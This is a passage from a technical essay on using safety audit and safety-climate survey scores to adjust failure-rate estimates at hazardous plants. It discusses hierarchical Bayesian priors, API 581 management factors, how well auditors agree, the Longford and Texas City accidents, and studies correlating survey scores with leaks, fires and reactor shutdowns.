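The columns for identical leak rates and for rates with a standard deviation of half the mean are hard to tell apart, even though in the second case an installation at the 95th percentile leaks nearly six times as often as one at the 5th. A simple test is to compare the variance of the counts with their mean. If every installation had the same rate, chance would make the two equal, so a higher variance suggests real differences. With 86 installations, however, chance alone can push the variance about 30 per cent above the mean, and the sixfold spread would raise it by about the same amount. Twelve years of leak data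 from a whole country's offshore industry are therefore barely enough to detect a sixfold spread in leak rates.

Real installations differ in size, so an analyst would compare each installation's failure count with the number predicted from its equipment. It also helps to split the period in two and check whether the same installations do badly in both halves.

Sometimes the real differences are obvious. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft guide for the US offshore regulator, analyse a textbook example with eleven sources of failure data. Each source covers 16 to 19 years, and together they had 27 failures, 12 of them from one source. The mean is 2.5 failures per source and the variance is 12.3, about five times the mean.

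Cross and Youngblood use a more formal test. They assume that all the sources share one rate, simulate new failure counts, and compare these with the real ones. A score of 0.5 would be a perfect fit, and this assumption scores 0.0002. But most of the evidence that the rates really differ comes from a single source. Without it, the variance would be 2.5 and the mean 1.5, and chance could explain that gap among only ten sources.

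### Letting the sites determine the prior

When sites' true failure rates differ, a hierarchical model can estimate by how much. It assumes that each site's rate is drawn from a distribution that describes the whole population of sites. The analyst estimates this distribution and the individual rates together, then uses the distribution as the prior for a new site.

For the eleven sources, Cross and Youngblood obtain a Gamma(1.00, 7.76) prior, which fits well, with a score of 0.44. It counts as much as one failure observed in less than eight years, so a site's own record soon outweighs it. The prior would have been stronger if the sources had been more alike. The data therefore determine the prior's weight, which was chosen arbitrarily for the emergency pump.

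The model also pulls extreme sites towards the average. Updating this prior with the record of the worst source, 12 failures in 18.5 years, gives a rate of 0.49 a year instead of the 0.65 observed. A source with no failures in 19 years gets 0.037 instead of zero. This usually improves the estimates, because extreme records tend to be partly due to luck. But if the worst site really is badly run, the model underestimates its failure rate by about a quarter. An analyst could use an audit to help decide which extreme records to accept without this adjustment.

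The analyst still has to choose the shape of the population distribution. Cross and Youngblood also tried a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of high rates. It fitted the eleven sources as well as the gamma did, but it implied a population average of 88 failures a year, when even the worst source had less than one. They sensibly preferred the gamma. A good fit to the observed sites therefore gives little information about the tail, where the worst-managed sites would be.

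If no single distribution fits, Cross and Youngblood suggest sorting the sites into groups with an algorithm and fitting each group separately. They demonstrate this on records of nuclear plants losing outside power. Of the 23 sources, the algorithm puts 14 in one group and five in another, and leaves four as outliers.

The result is not very informative, because the algorithm seems to have sorted the sources mainly by how long their records were. The two groups have similar rates, 0.10 and 0.07 losses a year, but one contains only sources with 7 to 14 years of data and the other only sources with 17 to 22. Cross and Youngblood recommend giving the algorithm more information where possible, such as the manufacturer or the operating temperature. An audit score could also be included, but it is more natural to put the score directly into the model.

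### Estimating the weight of an audit score

A hierarchical model with an audit score as a predictor can take this form:

log(rate at site i) = log(gᵢ) + c + b × sᵢ + uᵢ

Here gᵢ is the rate expected from the site's equipment, sᵢ is its audit score, and uᵢ is whatever makes the site differ from others with the same equipment and score. The analyst estimates b, c and the typical size of uᵢ from the failures at many sites. If b is close to zero, the score has no predictive value. If uᵢ is typically large, most of the difference between sites is not explained by the score.

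API 581 uses a special case of this formula. With logarithms to base 10 and the score in per cent, it fixes b at −0.02 and c at 1, and sets uᵢ to zero for every site. It therefore assumes that a questionnaire captures all the differences between sites with the same equipment and damage. Management factors may not average 1, and estimating c from data would also solve this problem, because the fitted model has to roughly reproduce the total number of failures.

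This needs less data than one might expect. Suppose API's coefficient is right and the scores of the 86 Norwegian installations typically lie about 10 percentage points from their average. A score 10 points lower would then mean 1.6 times as many leaks. With 104 leaks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this factor would run from roughly 1.3 to 2, even if the installations also differed moderately in other ways. A true factor below about 1.2 would be hard to distinguish from no effect. A company with only ten leaks would get an interval from about 0.85 to 2.9, which is too wide to show whether good scores went with fewer leaks.

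An industry could therefore check API's coefficient, at least for leaks, but the auditors would have to score every installation on the same scale and before the leaks occurred. If they scored an installation after a leak, the leak might lower the score, and the score would then appear to predict the leak.

Tewari and Paiva (2022), in *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, come close to this approach. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil and use records in which workers and inspectors note whether they saw safe or unsafe behaviour. With two kinds of observation, their model for each category of hazard is

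incident rate = β × (w₁κ₁ + w₂κ₂)

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the shares of unsafe behaviour in the two kinds of observation, and β stands for everything else that affects the rate. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and the model estimates them from the incidents. Tewari and Paiva tested it in a simulated workplace with three kinds of observation, of which only the formal inspections were unbiased. After about 100 days the model gave these inspections the most weight.

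The data can therefore show which kind of observation to trust more, but not whether the observations predict incidents at all. The formula assumes that doubling the unsafe share doubles the incident rate. Tewari and Paiva could relax this assumption by raising the share to a power and estimating the exponent, which would be 0 if the observations did not predict incidents and 1 if the assumption were correct.

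They also applied the model to two large maintenance projects at a petrochemical plant, with 60 categories of hazard. They say these results can't be evaluated quantitatively because nobody knows the true risks. The model compares hazards within a project, not sites with different management. It concerns injuries to workers and leaves out risks from processes and equipment, so the estimated weights can't be used to adjust the PFD of a relief valve.

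In their simulation, each time an observer records unsafe behaviour, the incident rate for that hazard falls by 3 per cent because people respond to the finding. A similar effect at real sites would complicate any attempt to estimate b. If sites respond to bad audits, those with the worst scores may improve the most, and the estimate of b would then be too small even if the auditors judged every site correctly on the day.

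## The case against turning management quality into a number

Multipliers, barrier weights, Bayesian networks and adjusted priors all build management quality into the failure estimate. Some critics would leave it out. They value audits and surveys because these reveal weaknesses that a site can fix, such as relief valves overdue for testing. But they think converting the findings into a probability implies more precision than the evidence supports. They would rather read the audit alongside the generic estimate and judge the two separately.

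Most of these critics write about safety culture or risk assessment in general, and few discuss management factors specifically. Several of their arguments apply equally to the generic figure.

### Culture as a condition for action

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on past disasters to criticise how AI developers approach safety. They warn that the elements of a safety culture have no predictable effect on risk. They write that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that an organisation can install. In their view, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. For example, a culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the override holds only if the organisation has decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

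Plants with the same safety-culture survey score can differ in whether workers' reports make them safer. Suppose the fitters at two plants agree equally strongly that they can raise safety concerns. When a fitter reports an overdue relief valve, the manager at one plant shuts the unit down, while the manager at the other thanks him and keeps it running.

This is a good argument against fixed weights, such as the 15 per cent that ARAMIS gives safety culture for every rule-based action, but it doesn't show that culture has no stable average effect. A trial can measure a drug's average benefit even if the drug helps some patients and not others. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety, and they treat the value of safety documentation as an empirical question.

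### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as a property of a whole system that depends on how its parts interact. Kroll and colleagues, who build on her work, mention a mid-air collision that raised the question of whether pilots must follow an automatic traffic warning or may override it. An analyst has no PFD to multiply for a gap in the rules like this, because the gap is not a failure of any one safeguard. This is a serious limit on risk calculations, but it applies whether or not they include a management factor.

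Leveson also doubts that analysts can assess safety after the design is finished. *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post about one of her talks, reports her saying that hazard analysis can reveal problems but "cannot prove that no problems exist". The same is true of an audit, but a clean audit can still be evidence. Suppose one site in five has a serious weakness, and auditors find such weaknesses 70 per cent of the time. A clean audit then lowers the probability of a serious weakness from 20 to 7 per cent.

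Leveson added that analysts should not set out to confirm that a system is safe. If the auditors in this example set out to do that and find just 30 per cent of serious weaknesses, a clean audit lowers the probability only to 15 per cent. A management factor depends on this detection rate, which hardly anyone measures.

Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, also objects that historical data describe only the past, while systems tend to move towards higher risk. This objection applies to a two-year-old audit, but it applies even more to a generic failure rate based on decades of records from other plants. It is therefore no reason to prefer the unadjusted figure.

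### The crack that five inspectors missed

Larouzee, Martin and Calmon (2023), in *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT*, studied how people read radiographs of welds at French nuclear plants. Inspectors radiographed one weld three times between 2012 and 2015. Five qualified people read the films six times in all, and none reported a crack. In 2016 the weld leaked steam, and a second look at the old films revealed a mark 70 millimetres long, roughly a quarter of the way round the joint.

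The industry usually expresses the performance of an inspection method as the size of the largest defect it might miss. Larouzee and colleagues reject any attempt to express human performance as a defect size. A sharper film shows smaller cracks, but a hurried reader can overlook a crack of any length, so adding a few millimetres to the defect size doesn't represent the effect of haste.

But they don't reject probabilities. They adapted the CREAM method, which estimates the chance of human error from conditions such as time pressure, training and the state of the reading room. Their own figures show how fragile such estimates can be. They list 0.007 as the standard probability of wrongly identifying or failing to observe something, but use 0.07 in their worked example, and one of these is presumably a misprint. Checking the quality of a film includes six steps with this probability of error.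 If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 4 per cent with the lower value and 35 per cent with the higher one.

The project partners chose to promote debate about human factors among inspectors instead of working to improve error probabilities. Plant operators have used the method to prepare inspections and decide what to watch during them. This is close to what the critics recommend for audits.

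### Two auditors at the same site

Kuusisto (2000), in *Safety management systems*, tested whether different people give the same site the same audit score. At six American companies, he and an evaluator from the company each rated 30 safety activities from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). They gave the same rating in fewer than half the cases. He also measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance.

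The table also shows how the disagreement would affect a management factor. It converts each set of ratings to a percentage, from 0 for the lowest possible total to 100 for the highest, and puts the percentages into API 581's formula. This is only an illustration, because Kuusisto used a different questionnaire from API's.

| Company | Kappa | Kuusisto's score | Company's score | Larger factor divided by smaller |
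|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.21 | 76% | 68% | 1.4 |
| II | 0.16 | 83% | 74% | 1.5 |
| III | 0.47 | 76% | 64% | 1.7 |
| IV | 0.21 | 90% | 69% | 2.6 |
| V | 0.00 | 93% | 100% | 1.4 |
| VI | −0.03 | 81% | 20% | 17 |

For a site-wide factor, the kappa values understate the agreement between the two ratings. At company V, the ratings were identical for 24 of the 30 activities, but kappa is zero because the company's evaluator gave every activity the top mark. Disagreements about single activities also partly cancel in the total. Company VI's evaluator may have read the scale upside down, which would explain the very poor agreement there. With that evaluator's ratings reversed, the two totals are almost the same.

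Methods that adjust each barrier separately benefit less from this cancelling. One step on a four-point scale is 33 percentage points. In ARAMIS, a one-step disagreement about competence changes the PFD of a rule-based action by a factor of 1.7 if the design PFD is 0.1 and by a factor of 3 if it is 0.01. A single disputed rating can therefore matter as much as the whole disagreement for most of these companies.

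Kuusisto found better agreement in Finland, where he and groups of students rated three companies from the same information. Kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.83. Much of the disagreement in America may therefore have come from differences in what each person knew about the site. Kuusisto's visit to company IV, which had almost 3,000 employees, lasted three hours.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments* (2005) reviewed the research on safety management audits, including those for process safety. In the institute's *OHS management audits differ in what they assess and how*, one of the reviewers recalls that agreement between auditors was "surprisingly low" in the few cases where anyone had examined it. She considers this a small problem for a first assessment of a site, but a real one when people use audits to track progress or certify that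 a site meets a standard. Multiplying a failure rate by an audit score requires at least as much agreement between auditors as certification does.

Complete risk assessments vary far more than audit scores. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, review exercises in which several teams, free to choose their own methods, assessed the same plant from the same data. Their estimates often differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and sometimes by a factor of a million. Rae and colleagues conclude that analysts should use risk assessments to find ways of managing risk, without relying heavily on their accuracy.

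A management factor between 0.5 and 8 can't make an estimate with errors of this size much better or much worse. The factor is more useful when one team uses the same model to compare two sites, because many of the other errors then cancel.

### When documents and survey answers mislead

The auditors may also agree and still be wrong. Kuusisto concluded from written instructions that company IV investigated its near misses. The company's own evaluator gave these investigations the lowest mark, apparently because nobody followed the instructions. *Yrityksen turvallisuuden hallintamenettelyt työturvallisuustason mittarina*, a Finnish thesis on a scoring method called Halmeri, found that the scores often contradicted the views of staff, and concluded that the scores can't reliably show how well a company's safety procedures work.

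Asking the staff directly creates other errors. Cram (2015), in *A Paradigm Shift In Organisational Safety Culture Evaluation And Training*, discusses problems with question order, rating scales, bias and sample choice. A low response rate alone can make a survey nearly useless. At Savannah River, only 34 per cent of recipients answered. At that rate, if 80 per cent of respondents say that they can raise concerns safely, the true share among all recipients could be anything from 27 to 93 per cent, even if every respondent is honest.

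Fear also hides differences between sites. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations in which employees keep bad news to themselves. Suppose 40 per cent of the staff at one site fear retaliation, but half of them hide it in the survey. At another site, only 20 per cent fear retaliation and all of them admit it. Both surveys would show 20 per cent. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the error comes from the fear that the survey is supposed to measure.

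### The audit before the Longford explosion

In September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, killed two workers. About six months earlier, a team from Esso's parent company, Exxon, had assessed Esso's safety management system and reported favourably on it.

*The Esso Longford Gas Plant Accident* (Dawson and Brooks, 1999), the royal commission's report, describes how a heat exchanger became extremely cold after a flow of warm oil stopped, then broke when operators let warm oil back in. The commission found that Esso hadn't trained the operators to understand this danger and had never carried out a hazard study it had planned for that part of the plant. Training and formal safety studies are among the twelve areas that MANAGER covers, so an audit should be able to find these weaknesses. If the assessment had led to a score of 80 per cent under API 581,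 that score would have cut the plant's calculated failure rates to a quarter of the average.

One disaster at a site that passed its audit doesn't make audits worthless. Suppose 80 per cent of sites pass, and a site that fails is four times as likely to have a disaster. Half of all disasters would then happen at sites that passed, even though the audit is quite informative.

### Managing the score

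Most research on management factors took place when little depended on the result. If HSE had used the audits of the two chlorine sites to decide where people could build, the companies might have felt pressure to score better.

In API 581, an average question is worth about 1 per cent of the maximum score, so a site can cut every calculated failure frequency by about a fifth with five better answers. The incentive to raise the score is useful if the site can earn the points only by doing the work, such as testing its valves on time, but harmful if a new document earns them just as well.

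Kroll and colleagues call the harmful response symbolic compliance, in which an organisation produces the signs of safety without reducing the risk. They quote a description of such exercises as "expensive but meaningless rituals". An organisation can also respond to a bad result by changing the model. At Silicon Valley Bank, they write, a stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the risk department changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

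Reviewers can look for signs of such behaviour. Rae and colleagues treat results that exactly meet a required target as obviously contrived. An unusual number of audit scores just above a pass mark would be similarly suspicious. But a site that improves its paperwork a little every year would not show this pattern.

### Whether the objections survive

The usual reply is that anyone who uses an unadjusted figure is assuming average management without saying so. Rae and colleagues support this to some extent, because they list ignoring organisational failures among the flaws that make a risk assessment invalid. The critics can answer that they judge management separately rather than ignoring it. However, many decisions need a single answer. A planner who reads that a chlorine site is badly run must still decide whether to allow houses at 290 metres. Refusing them because of the audit also adjusts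 for management, but in a way that other people can't check as easily as a formula.

The objection about false precision therefore counts against applying the full factor without knowing how accurate the audit is, though it doesn't rule out every adjustment. If auditors' errors are typically larger than the real differences between sites, applying the full factor makes the estimates worse on average.

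Analysts can also state a range. CREAM gives four ranges for the probability of an error, depending on how much control people have over their work:

| Degree of control | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Strategic | 0.00005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | 0.1 to 1 |

These ranges are wide, and they overlap so much that an error probability of 0.05 fits two of them, which is a fair answer to the charge of false precision. But they don't help if all the auditors miss the same problems, and a decision-maker who needs one number may still pick the middle of the range.

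Another option is to let a bad audit raise the estimated failure rate but never let a good one lower it. A site with an average score then gains nothing by improving it, though sites still have reason to hide poor management. This rule biases the estimates upward. If half of all sites have a true factor of 0.4 and the other half 1.6, the average is 1. Raising the low factors to 1 makes the average 1.3, so the corrected rates predict 30 per cent too many failures. The rates are then no longer calibrated, though they may be acceptable for deciding where to build houses.

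Independent auditors have less reason to be generous, and unannounced visits give sites less time to prepare. But independent auditors may also know less about the site. At five of Kuusisto's six companies, the internal evaluator was stricter than he was, perhaps because insiders knew more about the faults. The insiders also had no obvious reward for a high score, and might have been less frank if higher scores had meant fewer inspections. Unannounced visits help auditors find visible problems, such as blocked exits, but a site can keep misleading records all year.

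The objection about incentives is therefore the hardest to answer. Keeping management out of the figure only partly avoids it, because a company can also prepare a flattering report for reviewers who don't use a formula. Kroll and colleagues point to a different use of numbers at large internet companies, where managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and engineers can delay new features when it exceeds the limit. Managers can often override this, but the companies deliberately make that difficult. Downtime happens often and is easy to measure, so nobody has to estimate the effect of culture.

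A chemical plant could similarly agree to shut down any unit whose relief valve is more than a month overdue for testing. Someone independent would still have to check that managers didn't move the test date.

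## Whether audit and survey scores predict failures

How much a management score should change a failure estimate depends on how well such scores predict failures. Researchers have compared scores with leaks, fires, reactor shutdowns and injuries, but rarely with safeguards that failed when needed. Better scores tend to go with fewer failures, but the effect is much smaller than the adjustments at the extremes of the MANAGER and API 581 scales. Most of the evidence comes from surveys rather than audits.

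### The two chlorine companies

Williams and Hurst set out to make a blind prediction. Assessors gave the two chlorine companies their management factors of 0.9 and 1.7 before seeing either company's safety records. The paper concludes that one company was about twice as safe as the other, as the audit had predicted. The table of reportable injuries per 1,000 employees shows a smaller difference:

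| Period | Company A (factor 0.9) | Company B (factor 1.7) | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1986 to March 1987 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 1.44 |
| April 1987 to March 1988 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.41 |
| January to March 1991 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 1.36 |

The two factors predict a ratio of 1.9. The observed ratio of 1.4 is only about half as large a difference on a logarithmic scale, so the audit correctly predicted the direction of the difference but overstated its size. Williams and Hurst say that other performance measures tended to confirm the result, but they give no figures.

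With only two companies, chance alone would pick the safer one half the time. The three periods aren't independent tests, because any lasting difference between the companies, such as the kind of work they did or how readily they reported injuries, would affect all three. Two of the periods ended four years before the paper appeared, so much of the comparison is with past injuries. The assessors hadn't seen the injury records, but they interviewed employees who had lived through those years, and the injuries may have influenced their answers.

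The injury rates also cover whole companies. Each chlorine site had five or six people during the day and one at night, so at company A's highest rate a site would have had one reportable injury in about twenty years. Chlorine releases were too rare to compare. Williams and Hurst rely on the Heinrich triangle, the idea that minor injuries and serious accidents occur in roughly fixed proportions, and they acknowledge that someone would have to repeat the experiment.

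Their observations also give a reason for caution about scoring documents. MANAGER includes questions about job descriptions, and only one of the companies had comprehensive ones. The company without comprehensive descriptions seemed, if anything, to recruit better staff.

### What a handful of sites can show

*Measures of safety management performance and attitudes to safety* (Hurst, 1996) compared the PRIMA audit and a questionnaire on safety attitudes with accident records at six major-hazard sites in four European countries. According to *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006), Hurst claimed strong support for the questionnaire but couldn't establish robust correlations with the sites' rates of leaks or lost-time injuries, and judged those data to be poor.

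Better records would not have helped much. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. To find its margin of error, statisticians convert it to

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n sites. Suppose the six sites had shown a correlation of 0.6 between good scores and good safety records. Then z is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.58, and the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from −0.4 to 0.95. Such a result would be compatible with an excellent audit, a useless one, or one that gives better marks to worse sites.

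The table applies the same formula to other sample sizes. It ignores the sign, and the last column assumes that the true correlation is 0.3:

| Number of sites | Smallest correlation clearly different from zero | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 8% |
| 13 | 0.55 | 17% |
| 28 | 0.37 | 34% |
| 63 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% |

Leaks are also too rare for a study of six sites. British major-hazard sites reported about 150 dangerous occurrences a year around 2000, according to figures that Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce. There were about 1,200 such sites, so each reported one every eight years on average. At this rate, six sites would have had about two in three years.

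Rosenthal and colleagues also summarise a two-year study by Mearns and others of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, one of the few to test a score for management practice as well as a climate survey. Higher total management scores were associated with fewer lost-time injuries in both years. The results for single topics were less stable. Installations with better marks for management commitment had a smaller share of employees who reported an accident in the first year, but more dangerous occurrences in the second. With 13 installations, chance could easily produce both results, so the study gives little support to methods that need a separate weight for each topic.

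Small studies can also produce strong correlations. Carder and Ragan, a consultant and a corporate safety director, developed a safety survey for a company with more than 50 facilities. At 12 of them, survey scores had a correlation of −0.87 with the average injury rate over three years. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to −0.96, so chance alone can't explain the correlation. But it is far stronger than larger studies have found, and it comes from the survey's own developers.

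### Leaks and fires

Offshore gas leaks are a better test of these scores than injuries are, because a large leak can destroy an installation. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compares survey answers from 2,188 employees of one oil and gas company with leaks on 28 installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks in the following 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

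This is encouraging, but significant correlations from samples as small as 28 tend to be too high. If the study used the conventional 5 per cent test, a correlation had to be at least 0.37 to count as significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, about a third of such studies would find a significant result, and all of those would overstate the correlation.

Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010) reach a similar conclusion in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)*. Using data on the whole Norwegian offshore industry, including a questionnaire for all employees on the installations, they found significant correlations between the number of leaks and the climate indicators. They also report that several earlier attempts to find root causes in these sources had been inconclusive. Their study was the most extensive, so it deserves more weight than the earlier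 ones, but a relationship that appears only after several attempts is probably not strong.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) covers 62 sites of a multinational chemical manufacturer. In 2007, 7,728 employees answered twelve questions about process safety, meaning the control of dangerous materials rather than the prevention of slips and falls. The researchers counted releases, fires and cases of property damage at each site in the year before the survey and the year after.

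The survey answers are probably related to incidents, though the evidence is limited. Twelve questions, three types of incident, four levels of severity and two years make 288 correlations. Fifteen were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about 14. But all 15 were in the expected direction, whereas chance would put only about half of them there. Fourteen of the 15 involve just two questions, whether the site does a good job of routine housekeeping and whether it promptly corrects health and safety problems. This clustering is less surprising than it looks because the tests overlap so much.

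Housekeeping had a correlation of −0.44 with minor fires in the following year. The question about whether managers focus on process safety in audits and inspections had no predictive value, with all 24 of its correlations between −0.05 and 0.07. This is some evidence against the view that formal management activities predict incidents, although the question measured employees' opinions of audits rather than the audits themselves.

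Another question, about whether operators may shut equipment down when a safety device fails, predicted failures no better. Payne and colleagues' own figures show that the answers varied more between sites (standard deviation 0.6 points) than the answers about housekeeping (0.4). This contradicts their suggestion that nearly everyone agreed with the question, leaving too little variation between sites to predict anything.

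The correlations are hard to interpret for two reasons. Payne and colleagues apparently used the number of incidents at each site without adjusting for its size, so if larger sites are also untidier, housekeeping would seem to predict incidents even if it had no effect. Minor releases also averaged about five per site in the year after the survey, with a standard deviation of 14, so a few sites with many incidents dominate the result.

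The study provides little evidence about serious events. It classed fires as minor if they caused less than $10,000 of damage. At the next level of severity, the 62 sites had only about six fires in the year after the survey, and the correlation between housekeeping and these fires was −0.08. The researchers left out the top level, which covered incidents with more than $150,000 of property damage, because such incidents were so rare.

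### Sixty-three nuclear sites

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey answered by 2,876 people at 63 of the 65 American nuclear power sites in the summer of 2010. Because nearly every site took part, the sample can't consist mainly of companies that were proud of their safety. The researchers cut the survey to 60 questions in nine groups, then compared each site's average with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

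Of the 22 correlations with the overall survey score, 21 were in the expected direction and 13 were significant. They averaged −0.26 for 2010 and −0.27 for 2011, so the score correlated about as strongly with the following year's measures as with those from the year of the survey.

Several of the eleven measures involve judgements about safety culture, which the survey also measures. Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attribute their findings to themes, such as human performance, that the researchers consider conceptually related to safety culture. Another measure counts the safety concerns that people, including the site's own workers, report to the Commission. Unhappy employees could lower the survey score and raise this count even if the equipment were in perfect condition.

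Unplanned reactor shutdowns are a less subjective measure. The overall score had a correlation of −0.37 with shutdowns in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. Correlations for single topics were less stable. The group of questions about training had the strongest correlation in 2010, at −0.46, but only −0.09 in 2011, so a training weight based on the 2010 figure would have been badly wrong a year later. This favours using a single site-wide score over separate topic weights, at least when the scores come from a survey.

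When a reactor shuts down because something has gone wrong, its protection system has usually worked. The number of shutdowns therefore measures how often the plant needed its safeguards, not how often they failed. Good management should reduce both, but a multiplier for one can't be derived from evidence about the other.

### Injuries and major accidents

Most published studies use injuries as the outcome, because there are enough of them to count. Morrow and colleagues cite three meta-analyses (Clarke, 2006; Christian and others, 2009; Beus and others, 2010) in which correlations between safety climate and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39. Squaring these figures shows that climate accounts for about 5 to 15 per cent of the variation in injury rates, with the rest due to other factors, including luck.

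The correlations with employees' own reports of how safely they behave were higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, but these are less useful to a risk analyst. *Safety management practices and safety behaviour* (2010), for example, surveyed 1,566 employees at eight hazardous plants in the Indian state of Kerala, who rated both their managers' practices and their own conduct. It found that training was the most important practice. But employees who want to please, or who like the company, will tend to rate both favourably, and the analysis did not use the plants' accident records.

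Smith and Wadsworth, in *Safety culture, advice and performance*, surveyed British organisations from various industries and found that a better safety climate was associated with better company safety performance. The association held after allowing for the type of industry, so it is less likely to be peculiar to one sector. However, the organisations reported their own performance in a questionnaire.

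Injury rates are a poor proxy for the risk of major accidents. Rosenthal and colleagues analysed about 15,400 American facilities that must report chemical accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The average facility had about three recordable injuries or illnesses a year, or about 120 over 40 years. It had only one reportable chemical accident in 40 years, and each such accident caused about one injury on average. The other 119 injuries and illnesses mostly reflect how well the facility prevents falls and similar mishaps.

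The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, is the best-known example of a company mistaking injury rates for a measure of process safety. The Baker panel, which reviewed BP's American refineries afterwards, found that the company had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made the same criticism of Esso after the Longford explosion. Esso had a very good injury record, but Hopkins argued that such a record is no indication of how well a company manages major hazards.

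Rosenthal and colleagues reply that many practitioners accept this view although no factual analysis seems to support it. Two disasters at companies with few injuries don't show that injury rates are useless, just as Longford didn't show that audits are useless. Injuries and process accidents may be related because the same managers may neglect both walkways and relief valves. Or a good injury record may be necessary for good process safety but not sufficient. In 2006 Rosenthal and colleagues were testing for a relationship by matching injury records with chemical accident reports. The nuclear study gives a hint that injuries and process safety can vary separately. In 2010 its survey score had a correlation of −0.37 with reactor shutdowns but essentially none (0.01) with injuries at the same sites.

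Accident trends after regulation are a cruder test of whether management systems prevent major accidents. From 1992, the US workplace safety regulator required hazardous plants to have formal procedures, such as for inspection and the management of change. The regulator projected that risk would fall by 80 per cent in the sixth to tenth years. Rosenthal and colleagues report no statistically significant trend in accidents from 1995 to 1999, and no clear decline in Europe after similar laws.

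This is evidence, though not decisive, against large effects from having a system on paper. The trend starts in 1995, so it can't show any earlier improvement, and it covers only the beginning of the projection period. Rosenthal and colleagues believe that many firms adopted the required procedures without managing safety effectively. They may be right, but this is hard to test because, as they also point out, neither the European nor the American rules provide a way to tell in advance whether a system is effective.

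### When accidents change the answers

Safety climate scores can also correlate with accidents because accidents change how workers answer the survey. Workers who have just seen a fire will probably rate their site's safety lower. Payne and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Brown and Holmes in which employees who had been in an accident gave their managers lower marks for safety than other employees. They also report that the meta-analysis by Beus and others found climate scores slightly better at reflecting past incidents than at predicting future ones.

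Their own data show the same tendency. Of the 15 significant correlations, ten are with incidents in the year before the survey and five with incidents in the year after. Payne and colleagues nevertheless judge climate to be about equally good as an indicator of earlier and later incidents, because the correlations are generally of similar size. In *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks*, the scores were also associated with leaks in both the 12 months before the survey and the 12 months after.

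Measuring safety climate before counting failures doesn't rule out reverse causation. A site with old, leaky pipes may have many leaks one year, which lead its workers to rate the safety climate poorly, and many leaks the next year because the pipes are still there. The survey would predict the second year's leaks even if safety climate had no effect on them.

Whether the conditions a score measures cause failures matters less for estimating a failure rate than for deciding what to fix, because the score can predict failures either way. An analyst mainly needs to know whether the score adds information to the site's own failure record. Suppose higher scores go with fewer incidents, with a correlation of −0.3 for both last year and next year, and the two years' incidents have a correlation of 0.6. After allowing for last year's incidents, the correlation between the score and next year's incidents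 falls to −0.16. If the two years' incidents have a correlation of 0.9, it falls to −0.07.

An audit or survey score is more useful when failures are so rare that last year's record is little help, just as a Bayesian prior matters more when data are scarce. But the published correlations come mainly from frequent incidents, for which the analyst needs the score least.

According to Morrow and colleagues, a five-year study by Neal and Griffin (2006) found that a group's safety climate influenced its members' motivation, which in turn influenced how safely they behaved. That behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, but climate itself did not. This is possible if each link between climate and accidents is real but only moderately strong. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between climate and accidents would be only about 0.13.

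An accident can also raise survey scores if managers respond with visible attention to safety. In a master's thesis, James (2023) found that the worksite with the worst safety performance, which had recently had a lost-time injury, had the highest climate score of those surveyed. A single worksite is weak evidence, but it shows that the bias can raise scores as well as lower them. Similarly, Smith and Wadsworth found that professional safety advice sometimes went with better performance and sometimes with worse, which may be because more dangerous organisations employ more advisers.

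For the same reason, the Baker panel's 2006 survey at BP's refineries can't show whether an earlier survey would have given warning of the Texas City explosion. Payne and colleagues used two of the panel's questions in their own survey. Answers to the question about prompt correction of problems predicted some incidents, but answers to the one about operators' authority to shut equipment down predicted none.

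### How large a correction the evidence justifies

A correlation is not a management factor, but an analyst can convert one into the other. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, a site whose score is one standard deviation worse than average will have more failures than the average site by a proportion of

|r| × (standard deviation of the failure counts) / (mean of the failure counts)

For the nuclear shutdowns in 2010, this is 0.37 × 1.27 / 1.05, or 45 per cent. The table does the same for the three measures at the nuclear sites that depend least on anyone's opinion of the safety culture:

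| Outcome | Correlation, 2010 | More at a site with a poor score | Correlation, 2011 | More at a site with a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns | −0.37 | 45% | −0.27 | 33% |
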